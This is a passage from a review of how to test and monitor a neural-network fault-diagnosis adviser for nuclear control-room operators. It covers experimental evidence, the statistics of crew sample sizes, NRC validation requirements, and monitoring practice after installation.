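The gains in speed are convincing. The comparison of these two groups used 34 statistical tests, so one or two significant results would be likely by chance, but the differences in reaction and recovery time are far too large to be explained that way. Part of the gain came from the adviser's ability to report a fault before its alarm sounded. It is less clear that the adviser also helped people understand what was wrong.

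The adviser made little difference in the alarm flood, when operators most needed help. The only significant change was that its users acknowledged more alarms, and this could well be due to chance. Colouring the alarms by priority may have helped more. Fewer people failed in the second group than in the first, but this too was one of many tests and would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

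Abbas and colleagues compared people with and without the adviser, but they appear to have reanalysed the same two groups rather than run a new trial. The adviser's users were faster and found the workload lighter, but they scored lower on situational awareness, although the paper's abstract lists increased awareness among the benefits. The consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. Eye tracking showed that people with the adviser looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures, which may explain both the speed and the lower awareness.

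The experiment cannot show whether participants relied on the adviser too much, because Abbas and colleagues treated its suggested settings as optimal and counted any departure from them as error. This is reasonable if the advice is always right, but a participant who sensibly rejected bad advice would have scored badly.

The trust ratings are also hard to interpret. One participant ignored the adviser, worked from the on-screen procedures and failed, then gave the adviser a higher trust score than a participant who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the first participant believed the advice would have led to a better result. Predicting reliance from the questionnaire would have given the wrong answer for both participants.

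One older experiment tested a task closer to diagnosis in a nuclear plant. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right abnormal operating procedure. The students had backgrounds similar to those of new operators and had passed a qualification test. With the system, they made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time to decide.

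### Making automation visible at Halden

Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson tested a related idea with licensed operators in the full-scope simulator at Halden in Norway. *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2021) reports performance benefits from displays that show what a plant's automatic systems are doing, so that operators don't have to infer it from the behaviour of pumps and valves.

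The automation in the Halden work controlled equipment and was not a neural network giving a diagnosis. Its activity is also easier to display, because closing a valve is a definite action, while a map of relevance scores shows only which readings a network used. The work supports showing operators what an adviser is currently doing, for example that it has excluded a sensor or is still collecting data, but it is weak support for showing them explanations of the network's reasoning.

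### Students in place of operators

Researchers test students because licensed operators are few and expensive. The NRC has examined how well results from students apply to operators. Watkins and colleagues explain that the agency ran three large experiments on common control room tasks to develop a method that works with novices. It then ran a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator, and reports that the results further validated the earlier findings.

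The experimenters needed tight control to make the comparison, because operators in a free-running exercise can reach a good outcome by many routes. A former operator on the research team therefore played the supervisor and gave every participant similar directions. This setup suits studies of how demanding it is to find a gauge or operate a control, but the supervisor is also the person who would normally decide whether the crew believes a diagnosis. The validation therefore provides little evidence about whether novices and operators would reject the same wrong advice.

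Even the direction of the difference is uncertain. Students might accept more wrong diagnoses because they know less about the plant, but operators might also accept them, since they may have learned from years of reliable equipment that checks rarely find anything. The formaldehyde experiment gave mixed evidence. Among the few participants whom Abbas and colleagues examined closely, those with more industry experience tended to prefer the written procedures to the AI, but across all participants, those more familiar with control rooms made more use of the AI's suggestions.

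Students are still useful for questions that do not depend on knowledge of the plant. Ulrich and colleagues expect perception to vary little with expertise, so tests with students in a simplified simulator can show whether people notice a warning or misread a colour. A designer could use such tests to reduce ten versions of a display to two, then use licensed crews to test how operators decide whether to believe the diagnosis.

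### What changes with repeated use

Most people in these trials used the adviser for a few hours at most, whereas an operator might work with it for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, over half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes with experience.

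They separate four effects, which are easiest to see in an example. Imagine that crews in four groups all reach their tenth exercise.

| Crews at the tenth exercise | Faults correctly diagnosed |
|---|---|
| Have never had the adviser | 70% |
| Have the adviser for the first time | 82% |
| Have had the adviser throughout | 76% |
| Had the adviser for nine exercises and have now lost it | 64% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain from using the adviser for the first time, here 12 points. The *habituation effect* is the further change as crews get used to it, here a loss of 6 points, perhaps because they check less. These add up to the *global effect*, a gain of 6 points, which is what a plant would eventually get from installing the adviser. The *skilling effect* compares crews who have just lost the adviser with crews who never had it. Here it is a loss of 6 points, which suggests that crews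 have become worse at diagnosing faults on their own.

A trial in which each crew makes one short visit measures roughly the immediate effect, which is twice the gain the plant will eventually get. Switching the adviser on and off at random between exercises does not solve this problem. Late in such a trial, the experimenter could be comparing crews used to having the adviser (76%) with equally experienced crews who are temporarily without it (64%). The difference is again 12 points, but half of it arises because using the adviser has weakened the crews' own skill.

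Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. Some participants have the adviser throughout and some never have it. Others start without it and receive it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. Comparing the groups at any one time gives all four effects.

The design is an imperfect fit for control rooms. It assumes that one participant's experience with the algorithm does not influence another's decisions, but crews at the same plant talk to each other. It also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout, so nobody could retrain the network during the trial. The main obstacle is that a plant has only a handful of crews. Spreading them over so many groups would leave one or two in each, so several plants would have to take part.

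### How many crews are enough

Suppose each crew in a trial receives one wrong diagnosis and nobody follows it. This is encouraging, but it does not mean that crews would never follow one. If the true chance of following it is *p*, the chance that *n* independent crews all reject it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

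upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent crews or people, none of whom followed the wrong diagnosis | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 23 | 12% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If a test used three crews, as at Idaho, and none followed the wrong diagnosis, the result would still be compatible with most crews following it. With 23 people, the size of one group in the formaldehyde experiment, the limit would be 12% if none followed it and about 19% if one did. Neither trial supports even these limits, because no participant in either was given wrong advice.

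The nine operators at Idaho count as three for this purpose, because they worked in three crews and the members of a crew decide together. Giving each crew several wrong diagnoses adds limited information, since a careful crew will tend to reject all of them. Three crews with five wrong diagnoses each make 15 decisions. If the correlation between decisions by the same crew is 0.5, those 15 are equivalent to only about 5 independent decisions, and the upper limit is still 45%.

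Comparing two displays takes even more people. An experimenter needs about 80 independent crews for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong acceptances from 40% to 20%, and no plant can supply that many. Having every crew use both displays would reduce the number, but what a crew learned from the first display would affect how it used the second.

A designer can therefore realistically compare displays only by testing them on students or other large groups. A trial with a few licensed crews can still reveal serious problems, though it gives only weak evidence that a display is safe. If half of all crews would follow a certain wrong diagnosis, there is a 98% chance that at least one of six crews in a trial will follow it.

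### What regulators ask for

As of 2026, an American plant installing a neural-network adviser would have to justify it mainly under general rules on plant changes and control room design. The NRC's rule on changes to operating plants (10 CFR 50.59) allows some modifications without prior approval, but not those that would, for example, more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions. The evaluation has to include the crew's response, because even if the adviser cannot operate anything, a wrong diagnosis can lead the crew to operate the wrong equipment.

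If NRC staff review the design, they use NUREG-0711, a guide to the whole human factors programme, as well as the display guidelines in NUREG-0700. NUREG-0711 calls for an "integrated system validation" before the new design goes into service. In this validation, crews who represent the plant's operators and did not help design the system work through realistic events in a high-fidelity simulator. The events should include instrument and display failures as well as plant faults. The applicant measures the plant's behaviour and the crew's performance, awareness and workload, and compares the results with criteria it set beforehand.

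This is close to the trial a neural-network adviser needs, and wrong diagnoses fit naturally among the failures to include. But neither guide limits how often crews may accept a wrong diagnosis, so the applicant has to propose a limit and defend it. Given the sample sizes above, a validation with a few crews cannot show that the rate is low. The applicant would need to combine the crews' results with larger tests of the network alone and with evidence that the crew or the protection system would catch a wrong diagnosis in time.

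Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that much of the NRC's human factors guidance comes from operating experience and from research in fields such as aviation and defence, with few experiments in nuclear settings. They intend their own studies to help fill this gap, but the studies have no regulatory force.

In 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper offers principles for developers and operators, including the need to consider how people work with the system, but it is not a licensing standard. A plant should discuss a planned trial with its regulator before running it, because repeating a validation with licensed crews would be expensive.

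### Training and monitoring after installation

Before crews use the finished display in a real transient, their training should include cases where the display is wrong. The plant should also record how quickly and accurately crews perform in exercises without the adviser. If they get slower or less accurate from year to year, they are losing a skill they will need when the adviser fails or reports an unfamiliar state.

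Because real transients are rare, most of the data on how crews rely on the adviser will come from regular simulator training. If six crews each face two wrong diagnoses a year, the plant collects 12 decisions. That is too few to prove that crews rarely accept wrong diagnoses, but two or three acceptances in one year would be a clear reason to investigate. The instructors should vary the wrong diagnoses, or crews will learn to recognise the exercise.

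For each diagnosis, in training or in operation, the plant should record:

- the sensor readings, the diagnosis and the confidence on the screen
- the version of the network and the display
- what the crew checked, which procedure it opened and when
- the fault that maintenance staff or instructors later confirmed

Much of this is already in the control system's logs, which record alm acknowledgements, opened screens and control actions. Amazu and colleagues argue that such logs can be used to study how operators behave without laboratory eye trackers and electrodes. The logs do not record why a crew accepted a diagnosis, so someone still has to ask the operators afterwards. The logged history would also give operators the list of earlier faults that the Idaho crew wanted.

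Retraining the network or changing the display interrupts this record. Before installing a new version in the control room, the plant should rerun the old test cases and tell crews which diagnoses have changed. It should then repeat the exercises that give crews wrong advice, using errors the new version has made.

The plant should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the adviser. Possible grounds are a wrong diagnosis given with high confidence during a real transient, or operators repeatedly accepting wrong diagnoses in training. The plant must be able to withdraw the adviser in practice, which is another reason for crews to keep diagnosing faults without it.
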